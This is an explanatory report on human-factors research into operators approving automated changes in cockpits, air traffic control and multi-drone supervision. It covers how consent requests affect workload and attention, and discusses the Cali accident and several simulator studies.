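# Human approval of automated changes and its effect on workload and attention

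## What it means for a machine to ask before it acts

Many automated systems can plan a change and carry it out, but only after a person approves it. Airliners, drone control stations, hospital computers and desktop operating systems all have versions of this arrangement, and a current example is AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined it since the 1970s, at first mostly in aviation and remote control. The arrangement is appealing because the machine does the work while a person still makes the final decision. But approving changes is also work, and someone who does it dozens of times a day may stop doing it carefully.

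### One route change under four arrangements

An airliner is two hours from its destination when a line of thunderstorms forms across its planned route. Under manual control, the pilots study the weather, choose a detour, check the fuel and fly the new headings themselves. Under management by consent, the flight management computer (the onboard system that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it) works out a detour and displays it, but the aircraft keeps to the old route until a pilot approves. The prompt asking the pilot to accept or refuse the detour is a consent request. Under management by exception, the computer works out the detour and turns the aircraft onto it without waiting for approval, though a pilot can stop or reverse the turn. Under full automation, the aircraft takes the detour, and the pilots have no part in the decision and may have no way to countermand it.

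The terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" come from Charles Billings's work on cockpit automation at NASA. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, described a continuum from flying by hand to what he called autonomous operation, and Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended his guidance to air traffic management. His continuum has more steps than the four above, including management by delegation, in which the pilot gives the autopilot a specific instruction, such as a heading or an altitude. A pilot who has given that instruction already knows what the aircraft is about to do, whereas a pilot who is asked for consent has to find out.

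Billings knew of only one case of consent in the aircraft of his day. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot took an enabling action. He saw advantages in requiring consent, because it keeps the crew involved and aware of what the automation is about to do, and lets them stop an action that is wrong for the moment. Airline pilots have since shown a strong preference for it. Billings also expected it to matter more once "smart" decision-making systems arrived, because it is one way to keep watch over them. But the consent had to be informed, and he thought that nobody yet knew how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory".

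Billings had large steps in mind, such as a new phase of flight or a critical procedure, and a flight contains only a handful of those. But his definition does not specify the size of the change. A designer could use the same name for a system that requires consent for every small adjustment of heading, which would make the pilot's job very different.

### Where consent sits on the level scale

An older scheme on the same subject comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels of automation, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never intended the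 scale as a design guide.

Two of the ten levels concern approval and veto. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the condensed wording that most people know. At level 5, which is management by consent, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Management by exception includes level 6 but also covers cases where the person can object only after the computer has acted. *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* (Olson and Wuennenberg) gives the example of a drone that starts a manoeuvre to avoid a collision and lets its operator intervene afterwards.

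The Patriot air defence missile system can run in two modes, which Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic. In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and her co-authors attribute the friendly fire to problems in the automatic mode, and judge 15 seconds too short to rule out a false radar target or identify an aircraft as friend or foe. When operators have no time to use their veto, the system is close to fully automatic in practice, whatever its level on the automation scale.

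The scale also describes each request separately and doesn't measure how repeated requests affect the person answering them. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the original table described the levels "for a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A pilot works at level 5 whether they approve one detour on a flight or forty.

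### The work that a request creates

The machine takes over planning and carrying out a change, but a person now has to check it, and it is not obvious whether the checking adds more work than the machine removes. If there are many changes to check, the person may start approving them without thought, and the approval then protects nobody.

Researchers have long suspected that automation exchanges one kind of work for another. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove that operator from the system, yet still leave the same person tasks to do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, likewise hold that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and that the change can create new demands for coordination. A consent request is an unusually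 clear example because one can list the demands it creates.

The pilot must first notice the request, which can be hard because a cockpit is full of displays and a flight management computer shows only a small part of its contents at a time. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, calls this the keyhole property, which requires the pilot to realise that a piece of information is needed and then remember which page holds it.

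The person approving a change must next understand the proposal, including any effects that are not displayed prominently. Olson describes flight management computers that delete every vertical constraint in force (the altitude limits at points along the descent) when the landing runway is changed. They do this because the old limits may not suit the new runway, but pilots do not expect the deletion, so they often do not look for it or notice it. A pilot who approved the change after reading only the name of the new runway would unknowingly approve the deletion too.

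The pilot must then judge the proposal, and this is the step where the saving in work is most doubtful. Pilots who plan a change themselves decide, as they plan, how they will tell whether the automation is doing the right thing. Olson counts this as part of the planning role. Under management by consent, the computer has done the planning, so the pilot must work out those criteria when the proposal arrives. To check properly that a detour is wide enough, for example, or that it leaves enough fuel to hold before landing, the pilot may have to repeat much of the work that the computer was supposed to take over.

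Finally, the pilot returns to the interrupted task and has to remember where they left off. This step is easy to miss when counting the work involved, because it happens after the key press.

Approving a computer's proposals can take a pilot more or less time than working by hand, depending on how many there are, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a pilot needs four minutes to plan and enter a detour by hand, and makes two on a long flight, for a total of eight minutes. Suppose also that properly checking a computed detour takes fifty seconds. If the computer proposes the same two detours, the pilot spends less than two minutes on them. But a computer can easily search for better routes throughout the flight. If it finds twelve worth proposing, the pilot spends ten minutes checking them, which is longer than planning two by hand, even though each request takes less effort than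 a manual detour.

The pilot can easily avoid spending those ten minutes by pressing "accept" after two seconds, so that twelve requests take 24 seconds. Measured workload would fall sharply, and the pilot might well agree that it had, but all the time saved would come from skipping checks. A figure for time saved therefore means little without a figure for how well the person was checking.

Management by exception removes the request for approval, but Olson and Wuennenberg warn that it may require even more of the operator, who must recognise what the system is doing, work out why, and have some means of intervening. The operator now monitors the system instead of answering prompts, and people are rather bad at monitoring. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of automated jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility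 and very little to do". According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), turning active controllers into passive monitors can be problematic, especially when society still holds the person responsible for the result.

### Informed and nominal approval

Approval is informed when the person understands what the change will do before approving it, and nominal when the person approves it without that understanding, whether from haste, habit or lack of information.

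Whether approval is more than nominal depends partly on the person and partly on the request. Johnson and colleagues write that a person approving an action depends on the computer for the action itself, the reasoning behind it, and the computer's level of confidence. Olson and Wuennenberg add that the person needs time to consider these, and note that time pressure can make informed consent hard to obtain. If the flight computer displays a detour without a reason and allows only seconds to answer, even a diligent pilot can give only nominal approval.

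Informed approval can still be mistaken. For example, a pilot may understand a detour perfectly and misjudge the storm. Nominal approval usually turns out well, because most proposals from a decent system are good. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both cases the log shows an accepted route and the aircraft lands safely. The difference shows only when a proposal is bad, so the useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the person refuses. A pilot who accepts everything has a catch rate of zero, even if a thousand flights end safely.

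### Four failures of attention under one name

People who work with frequent prompts often call careless approval "approval fatigue". The phrase covers at least four different failures, which have different causes.

Vigilance decrement is people's tendency to miss rare events more often the longer they keep watch. An operator scanning a radar screen for an intruder that almost never appears is more likely to miss it late in the watch than in the first few minutes.

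Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. If the same chime accompanies every route message and the messages never matter, the pilot hardly notices it after a week. The pilot may still be rested and alert, and may react at once to a different sound.

Automaticity means performing a practised action without conscious attention to its content, as an experienced driver does when changing gear. A pilot who has accepted several hundred detours may still notice the prompt but press the key before reading it.

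Complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. Billings gives the example of devices that warn an airliner's crew if the aircraft is not set up correctly for takeoff. Manufacturers installed them as a backup to the crew's own checklist, but after years of dependable service some crews came to treat such devices as the main check. In two accidents, at Detroit and at Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before takeoff, and the warning systems failed to alert them. Billings says only that reliance on the devices may have affected the crews' behaviour. Calling a pilot complacent also requires a judgement about how much checking the remaining risk deserves, because it is to some extent sensible to read a route less closely after the computer has been right a thousand times.

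Suppose a pilot takes two seconds to accept a proposed detour that leads straight into a storm. Any of four causes could be responsible. The pilot might be in the sixth hour of the flight, the prompt might look exactly like a hundred harmless ones, the key press might have become a reflex, or the pilot might have read the first line and trusted the rest. The term "approval fatigue" fits all four, but it implies that the remedy is rest, which suits only some of them. A break might help a pilot who has become worse at noticing problems over a long watch. It would do little for one who has learned from long experience to trust the computer, though that pilot might check more closely after seeing it make a few mistakes.

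The name also obscures cases in which nothing has worn down. A rested, attentive pilot who takes nothing on trust may still approve the first request of the day without checking it if it comes with no explanation and only ten seconds to respond.

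## Airline pilots approving changes to the flight path

Airline pilots approve only a few large changes on each flight, are highly trained, and could die if they approve a bad change. If careless approval came only from answering too many prompts, they should rarely do it. In the late 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied how well pilots review such changes. They asked airline pilots which approval arrangement they preferred, and tested pilots in a simulator with clearances that would lead to trouble.

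### Which arrangement pilots prefer

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as their main reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

Each of these shifts makes sense by itself. A hurried pilot can do without another prompt, and a wrong change to something unimportant does little harm. But during an arrival, these considerations conflict. The crew is busy and short of time, which favours management by exception. The aircraft is also nearing the ground, where a wrong change can be fatal, which favours management by consent.

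Pilots also have practical reasons to want a say in changes before they happen. In the survey, 78.2 per cent had at some time been surprised by the automation, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson adds that more than 75 per cent of the override problems reported by pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits involved reprogramming the automation, and the rest involved taking manual control. A pilot who dislikes a change may therefore have to type new instructions while the aircraft is carrying it out, which is much more trouble than refusing the change before it starts.

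A survey of preferences can't show whether pilots use their control well. Their authority to refuse a change protects the flight only if they can recognise which changes to refuse.

### Goal conflicts and implementation conflicts

Most changes to a flight path begin with a clearance, which is an air traffic controller's permission or instruction to do something, such as descend to 11,000 feet. Traditionally, the controller speaks the clearance over the radio and a pilot enters it into the aircraft's computers. With data link, the controller sends a digital message that the computers can load directly. The pilots type less, but they still have to judge whether the change is right.

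Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguished two kinds of conflict that a pilot might need to catch. In a goal conflict, the clearance is wrong for the flight. It may be impossible, as when a controller tells an aircraft at 11,000 feet to "descend" to 13,000 feet, or possible but in violation of another constraint or regulation. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want, such as by doing less or more than the pilot expects.

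Olson describes a flight computer that deletes altitude limits without notice when a pilot changes the landing runway, which the pilot does not expect. Olson explains that the designers had in mind a switch to landing in the opposite direction, and that the computer cannot determine whether the pilot intends one. It therefore also deletes the limits when the controller merely moves the aircraft to a parallel runway and still expects the aircraft to meet them.

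Some of these conflicts are harder for a pilot to catch than others. The pilot only has to compare the cleared altitude with the present one to catch the impossible descent. Rereading the clearance won't reveal the deleted limits, because the clearance itself contains no error. The pilot has to suspect that the computer has made an additional change, and then find the page that would confirm it.

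### The simulator experiment

In their main experiment, reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, caused either by the goals in the clearance or by how the automation carried it out. They also varied the time pressure and the display design, which their 1999 paper describes as a comparison of graphics with text.

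The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they didn't refuse or stop changes when they should have. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The likely reason is the way pilots monitor a highly automated cockpit. According to Olson, they have moved away from a general scan of the instruments and now check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. Suppose a pilot selects a new runway and expects the computer to draw a new final approach. The pilot looks for the line and notices if it is missing. But if the computer draws the line and also deletes the altitude limits, the pilot sees the line, is satisfied, and has no prompt to open the page where the limits used to be.

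Olson reports that nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened one page that showed the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

These last results come from Olson's doctoral research, which covers the same topic as the 2001 article and appears to draw on the same experiment. Some of the pilots had a system that automatically loaded data-link clearances into the aircraft's computers. They knew less about the aircraft's current state than the other pilots did, and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to descend to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, they were slow to intervene or responded incorrectly, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they thought was faulty. Entering a clearance by hand is tedious, but it probably makes pilots look at the numbers.

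The evidence on trust only partly supports complacency as an explanation for poor detection. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, which fits complacency if pilots assume that controllers rarely make mistakes. But low trust in the automation was also associated with poor detection. If complacency about the automation were the main problem, pilots who distrusted it should have caught more. Perhaps they used it less and so knew less about how it behaves, although that is a guess.

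Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours in the aircraft were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system than pilots with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

### Uninformed approval without fatigue

Olson and Sarter based their explanation on the pilots' performance and on what the pilots said as they worked. They blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Under those conditions, even a rested pilot approves changes in name only. Eight descents are too few for requests to wear a pilot down, and every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots were not waiting for a rare event.

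The results make it unlikely that the requests in the simulator wore the pilots out, but they don't rule out a contribution from habit. The pilots already had thousands of hours of ordinary flying experience, and some may have learned during those hours to accept routine changes without much thought. The researchers also did not set out to vary the number of requests, so nobody can tell from their results whether the same pilots would have done worse after fifty requests.

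Olson describes an earlier study by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) that supports the same conclusion. Pilots used a complex planning aid that suggested route changes, and they often followed risky suggestions when the aid had not accounted for where hazardous weather was heading. Olson's interpretation is that an aid can take away pilots' authority without locking any controls. If its reasoning is too complex for them to judge, they can still refuse its suggestions but have no good grounds for doing so.

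### Clumsy automation

Time pressure made detection worse in the simulator, and in real flying that pressure is greatest in the phases when most changes need approval. This is an example of what researchers call clumsy automation, which removes work in quiet phases and adds it in busy ones. Olson reports that computerised cockpits have had little effect on pilots' overall workload. They have mostly shifted work from cruise, when workload was already low, to departure and arrival, when it was already high.

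The extra work comes from planning and making entries in the flight management computer. In cruise, the computer can follow the stored route for hours without new entries, but near an airport, controllers frequently change routes and altitudes, and each change may require more entries. A pilot flying by hand can turn left when instructed to, but a pilot using the computer may have to find the right page, type the name of a waypoint (a named point on the route), check the result and confirm it.

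The total time that automation saves a crew can mislead because it doesn't account for when the crew is busy. In a hypothetical flight, automation saves thirty minutes of work during a three-hour cruise but adds four minutes of work to the last fifteen minutes of the flight. The crew saves 26 minutes overall, but it had little use for the spare time during the cruise and may not have time for the extra work during the descent.

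If pilots must approve each change of route, they will receive the most requests when the route changes most often. People also check less well when they are hurried. According to a review that Olson summarises, people under time pressure use less of the available information or use it more superficially, and they tend to stick to one strategy.

### The Cali accident

The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, is the official account of the accident involving American Airlines Flight 965. On the night of 20 December 1995, the flight from Miami was descending towards Cali, Colombia. The aircraft was a Boeing 757, the type that Olson and Sarter's pilots flew. The airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The first officer was flying and the captain was handling the radio.

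At 21:35 the captain told the first officer that he had put a direct route to the Cali radio beacon into the flight management computer. The controller had also asked the crew to report passing Tulua, another beacon on the way. But when a pilot executed a direct route, this computer dropped every point in between from the display. The investigators listed this as a contributing factor, according to findings published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The case resembles the implementation conflicts that pilots later missed most often in the simulator, because the captain wanted a more direct route and the computer also removed a point that the crew still needed.

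A minute later the controller offered a different runway. The crew had expected to fly past the airport and land towards the north on runway 01. Runway 19 let them land straight ahead, towards the south, and they were running late. The two pilots agreed to it in a four-second exchange, in which the first officer said "we'll have to scramble to get down."

Aeronautica Civil lists eight things that the crew then had to do quickly, including finding and studying a new chart, speeding up the descent and keeping in touch with the controller. For three of the eight, the pilots had to enter the new approach in the flight management computer, compare the computer's version with the chart, and verify the entries. These would have been easy jobs in cruise, but the investigators concluded that the crew did not have enough time to do everything properly.

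The new approach used a beacon called Rozo, which the chart identified by the letter R. Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles east-northeast of Cali, had the same identifier. The computer's database could not hold two beacons under one identifier, so the company that supplied the data had given R to Romeo, because Bogotá is the larger city, and had stored Rozo under its full name. A pilot who typed R got a list of waypoints that had Romeo at the top and did not include Rozo.

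One of the pilots selected R and executed the change. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map showed the proposed course as a dashed white line running off the display to the east-northeast. When they pressed EXECUTE, the line became solid magenta and the aircraft turned to follow it.

The official findings, as the FAA reproduces them, do not specify which pilot executed the change, only that "one of the AA965 pilots" believed that the beacon was Rozo. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Crew’s Confusion Is Cited in Colombian Plane Crash*, named the captain. That is plausible, because the captain had told the first officer about his earlier entry, but the findings do not confirm it. They do state that the pilot who executed the change had not verified that the selection was correct, and had not obtained the other pilot's approval, which the airline's procedures required.

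The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The crew realised that something was wrong and turned right to get back in line with the runway, but by then there were mountains in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15, and the aircraft hit a ridge at about 8,900 feet while the pilots were trying to climb. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

At Cali, the computer displayed a proposed course and waited for a person to confirm it, as it would under management by consent, except that a pilot had asked for the change. Billings could treat delegation as different from consent because someone who gives an instruction is supposed to know already what the aircraft will do. The pilot at Cali pressed EXECUTE intending to fly to Rozo, but the course on the display led to Romeo.

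The airline's rule requiring oral approval added a second check, by a person. It is uncertain whether this would have saved the flight. Olson notes that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots share much the same picture of the situation. If one pilot had said "direct to Rozo" and the other had agreed, they would have followed the rule and the aircraft would still have turned. A first officer who looked at the map before agreeing would have had a much better chance of catching the error, because the line on the map ran off to the east and the airport was to the south.

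The investigators mostly blamed the crew's planning, their loss of awareness of where they were, and their failure to abandon the approach. They also faulted the crew for not going back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing and "demanded an excessive workload". Fatigue does not explain the accident well, since both pilots had been off duty for at least five days before the trip and the investigators found no evidence of impairment. There is also no sign that a stream of prompts had dulled their attention. The confirmation step did not cause the accident, but with a hurried crew and a misleading identifier, it failed to prevent it.

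### Air traffic controllers under management by exception

Busy pilots in the survey tended to prefer management by exception, which would at least spare them the prompts. Research on air traffic control shows the difficulties of this approach most clearly. In the 1990s, planners wanted to introduce "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other traffic. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong, instead of directing every aircraft.

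In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods explored what it might be like to work in an air traffic system that did not yet exist. They wrote incidents that could happen in such a system and asked experienced people to deal with them. For the incident they describe most fully, the participants were four working air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher, who had studied the proposed rules beforehand. They gathered around a drawing of a future radar display and talked through the problem with no fixed time limit.

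Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports had also become unreliable, and its crew had just reported starting to climb. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would go. One controller thought it would head for the nearest suitable airport, while another expected it to continue to its planned approach and hold there.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once and spacing them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. The group next considered leaving the pilots in charge and having them announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency would have no time to listen. They then considered taking over only the aircraft at the front of the stream, but worried about mixing aircraft under control with others flying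 as they pleased. Even a general warning seemed of little use, because nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do. In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence of a problem and doesn't yet know which aircraft it will affect, so the intervention has to cover many of them. This reduces traffic flow, adds to the controller's workload and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. A controller who waits will have better evidence but less time, and must give detailed orders to a few aircraft while the situation is already getting worse.

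Practice may not solve this. After intervening almost too late, controllers are likely to start stepping in earlier. But when they step in early, the feared conflict never happens, so they can't tell whether they needed to intervene. They may then gradually return to waiting longer, until the next close call.

This was a small study, and the incident was chosen to be difficult. Dekker and Woods say that other incidents in the same series, involving turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the choices about when and how to intervene depend on each other. The task had no clock, which made it less realistic, but the group failed to agree even without being rushed. The comparison with cockpits has a more serious limitation, because the controllers were supervising other people, some of whose plans they could not see. A flight computer that displays its next move should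 be easier to supervise.

The study also did not compare consent with exception. Its results are evidence against exception being an easy solution to the problems with consent, but they provide little evidence about which is better overall. With consent, the person does not have to decide when to act, because the request prompts them, though an approval can still come too late to be useful. Experiments with drone operators have shown an advantage for consent, but their work differs from a pilot's in several ways.

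Dekker and Woods doubt that having a computer decide when a person should step in would help with the double bind, because an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold usually comes too early or too late. An early alarm flags conflicts that the controller, who knows more about the situation, would not worry about, while a late one makes the controller take over when the problem is already hard to solve. They recommend that the computer instead keep the person informed of how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can ask questions and prepare to take over.

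An accident described by Olson shows what can happen when pilots cannot easily see how much control force the autopilot is applying. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at high altitude off San Francisco and slowly began to lose speed. The autopilot kept the wings level by applying more and more force. When the crew disconnected it, the force needed to hold the aircraft level caught them off guard, and the 747 fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered control.

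## Operators supervising several drones

A large military drone usually needs several people on the ground to run it. The US Department of Defense hopes to have one operator supervise several drones at once instead. Software would fly each drone and plan its tasks, while the operator would set goals, judge the plans and approve any use of weapons. Much of this job is checking, so researchers can measure the work of approval more directly here than in a cockpit. In a simulator, they can add a drone, shorten the time between consent requests or plant a mistake in the computer's advice, and see how busy the operator becomes.

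A drone operator's job differs from an airline pilot's in ways that affect the comparison. The operator is not on board, must keep switching between vehicles in different situations, and often approves a plan covering many tasks instead of a single change of course.

### Consent with one, two and four aircraft

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked 12 people to find targets using one, two or four simulated aircraft. Each participant worked under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's advice was always correct for one group and correct 95 per cent of the time for the other, and the researchers did not tell participants which group they were in.

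Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. The performance measures included how efficiently participants completed the mission and how many of the computer's wrong suggestions they detected. The advantages probably arose because manual control left people too little time to look after several aircraft, while management by exception relied on them to notice a bad decision before the computer acted on it. A consent request at least brings the decision to the operator's attention.

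The order in which people ranked the three arrangements by workload depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the advice. This would be expected if approving each change takes effort. Suppose each aircraft needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds. One aircraft then occupies a sixth of the operator's time and four occupy two-thirds, so an arrangement that feels easy with one aircraft could feel much harder with four.

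The sample was small, at twelve people, and only some of them received the imperfect advice. With an error rate of one in twenty, each person also had few errors to catch. In a follow-up experiment that automated more of the tasks, Ruff and a larger group of colleagues found no difference between the arrangements. The 2002 result therefore supports consent for that set of tasks, but it is weak evidence that consent is generally the best choice for someone running several drones.

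Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. The work grew much faster than the number of drones, mainly because there were many more interactions between the drones' tasks. The software let participants group drones into teams and manage each team's behaviour, so they did not have to direct every aircraft individually.

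### When checking takes longer than doing

In the drone studies so far, automation may have saved some time, though perhaps less than its designers hoped. US Air Force researchers found a task on which more automation made people slower. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of experiments with a simulator that lets researchers set the level of automation separately for each task. In the first experiment, participants planned routes for one or three aircraft at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time checking the advice of an imperfect decision aid.

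The result clearly shows that checking takes time, though the slower participants may simply have been more careful. A participant who accepted every route without looking would have finished sooner but let the aid's mistakes through. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that a highly automated system especially needs an efficient way to show the operator the reasons for its proposals.

In the next experiment, each participant divided new requests for images among the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to fulfil them. The researchers set each of these two jobs to either low automation, which required more manual selections, or high automation, which performed many of the steps. People finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Higher automation also seemed to help with a separate job, analysing images, probably because it left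 people more time to attend to new images promptly.

Participants in that experiment reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated it with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance was again better when the levels matched. With mixed levels, participants made mode errors, meaning they acted on a false belief about the automation's current setting. For example, an operator might wait for the computer to reroute an aircraft when that step is set to manual. Ruff and Calhoun warn that fine adjustments to the automation of each task could cause enough confusion to cancel the reduction in workload. A system that asks for approval on only some tasks could have the same problem, since the operator would have to remember which tasks those are.

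### Management by exception with four aircraft

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced better results for management by exception, but also a serious drawback. In Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, each operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The researchers compared four levels of computer support and two rates at which the operators had to change their plans.

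At the highest level of automation, the computer took steps such as arming a weapon unless the operator objected. This version of management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. These errors resemble the Patriot missile system's friendly fire in 2003.

Average performance can improve even as rare disasters become more common. If most aircraft reach their targets sooner but one occasionally bombs friendly forces, the overall score may still be high. Whether the extra speed justifies the added risk depends on what the vehicles are doing. A designer might reasonably let the automation change a route unless the operator vetoes it, but require the operator's consent before it uses a weapon.

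Operators performed worst with a level of support that Mitchell and colleagues had expected to help. The computer predicted when the operator might become overloaded, displayed the prediction on a timeline and suggested ways to reduce the workload. Many operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft for the whole mission, rather than just fix the next few minutes, and the attempt overwhelmed them.

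This level left the decisions to the operator, as management by consent does, but its failure is not good evidence against consent. The researchers blame the display of the computer's predictions, which led operators to work on a larger problem than they needed to solve. Showing more information about a proposal can therefore add work. Unlike Olson and Sarter's pilots, who lacked feedback about what the automation would do, these operators had a detailed forecast and tried to act on all of it.

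Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long aircraft waited for the operator. An aircraft could wait while the operator worked out what to do with it, while the operator dealt with another aircraft, or because the operator had not realised that it needed anything. The last kind of waiting made up most of the total. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, since even very capable aircraft require the person to stay aware of events. A consent request might shorten some waits by pointing out which aircraft needs a decision, but the other three aircraft get less attention while the operator answers it.

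### How often the planner asks

Two later experiments at MIT studied the rate of requests. In the first, reported in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), an operator supervised a simulated group of different kinds of unmanned vehicle that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work among themselves, and the operator decided which tasks belonged in the overall plan. The operator also identified targets from camera images, answered text messages and approved every weapon launch.

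As the situation changed, an automated planner looked for a better list of tasks. It could produce a new plan within seconds, but the researchers held plans back to control how often the operator heard about them. When the set interval had passed and the planner had a plan it rated above the current one, a button turned green and an alert sounded. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the new plan with the current one. The operator could then accept the new plan, reject it or try to modify it.

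When an operator ignored the alert, the vehicles kept following the last plan the operator had approved and could still swap tasks among themselves. The operator could also open the comparison screen at any time without an alert. A missed request therefore made the mission somewhat less efficient but did not leave a vehicle stranded.

Using the same simulation system, Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that human guidance improved the vehicles' performance by up to 50 per cent. People could steer the search towards remote areas where undiscovered targets were likely to be, whereas the planner could look only a short way ahead. Human help made no significant difference to tasks that needed precise and rapid calculation. Since human guidance could improve performance, the useful question was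 how often to ask for it.

Cummings and colleagues compared intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds between requests to consider a new plan. Each request offered a plan that the computer rated as an improvement. The researchers measured workload as utilisation, the percentage of time the operator was busy. Shorter intervals increased workload, and rapid replanning made the whole system perform worse. An operator who spends more time comparing schedules has less time to identify targets, and small improvements to a schedule may not make up for that.

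Operators created some of the extra work themselves. At least a third ignored the preset intervals, and some replanned rapidly on their own initiative. This increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Ignoring requests therefore does not necessarily save effort, and an operator who distrusts the planner may take over work it was already doing.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) gives some reasons for this behaviour. In surveys after each trial, about 35 per cent of participants were frustrated by the planner, and some did not understand what it was doing. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". This frustration differs from habituation because the operators were still paying attention to the proposals and disliked them.

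Participants who worked well with the planner, whom the researchers called "Consenters", performed better and had lower workload than the others. The researchers did not assign participants to this group, so the result does not show that following the prompts caused the difference. People with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the automation, and those with negative attitudes to drones tended to do worse. A skilled or well-disposed operator might have found the mission easier under any arrangement.

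The term "Consenter" can also mislead, because pressing the button meant agreeing to look at a plan, which the operator could then reject. The published measures cover busy time and mission results, not the share of bad plans that operators rejected. The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequent prompts take up operators' time and reduce performance, but it provides little evidence of how often operators approved plans in name only.

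Clare then tried to reduce the mismatch in priorities by letting operators change the planner's goals. Thirty participants ran missions with a fixed set of goals, with a choice of one goal at a time, or with any combination of equally weighted goals. They rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine goals, but workload and overall performance did not differ significantly between the fixed and adjustable planners. When operators had to choose a single goal, they did better at that goal, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke the mission's rules, for example by destroying a target without permission.

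### Letting operators set the rate

If frequent prompts cause too much work, one remedy is to let operators choose how often they come. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial to the simulation so operators could set the interval between prompts anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds. Operators could also switch the prompts off.

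The 29 participants were between 18 and 31 years old, and about a third had military experience. Each completed three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts set to arrive every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. If the planner always had a better plan ready, an operator who never turned the dial would hear about 30, 20 or seven prompts per mission, respectively.

People used the dial in 62 per cent of the missions. On average they lengthened the two short intervals and shortened the long one, but they did not all settle on the same rate. The starting value influenced their choices.

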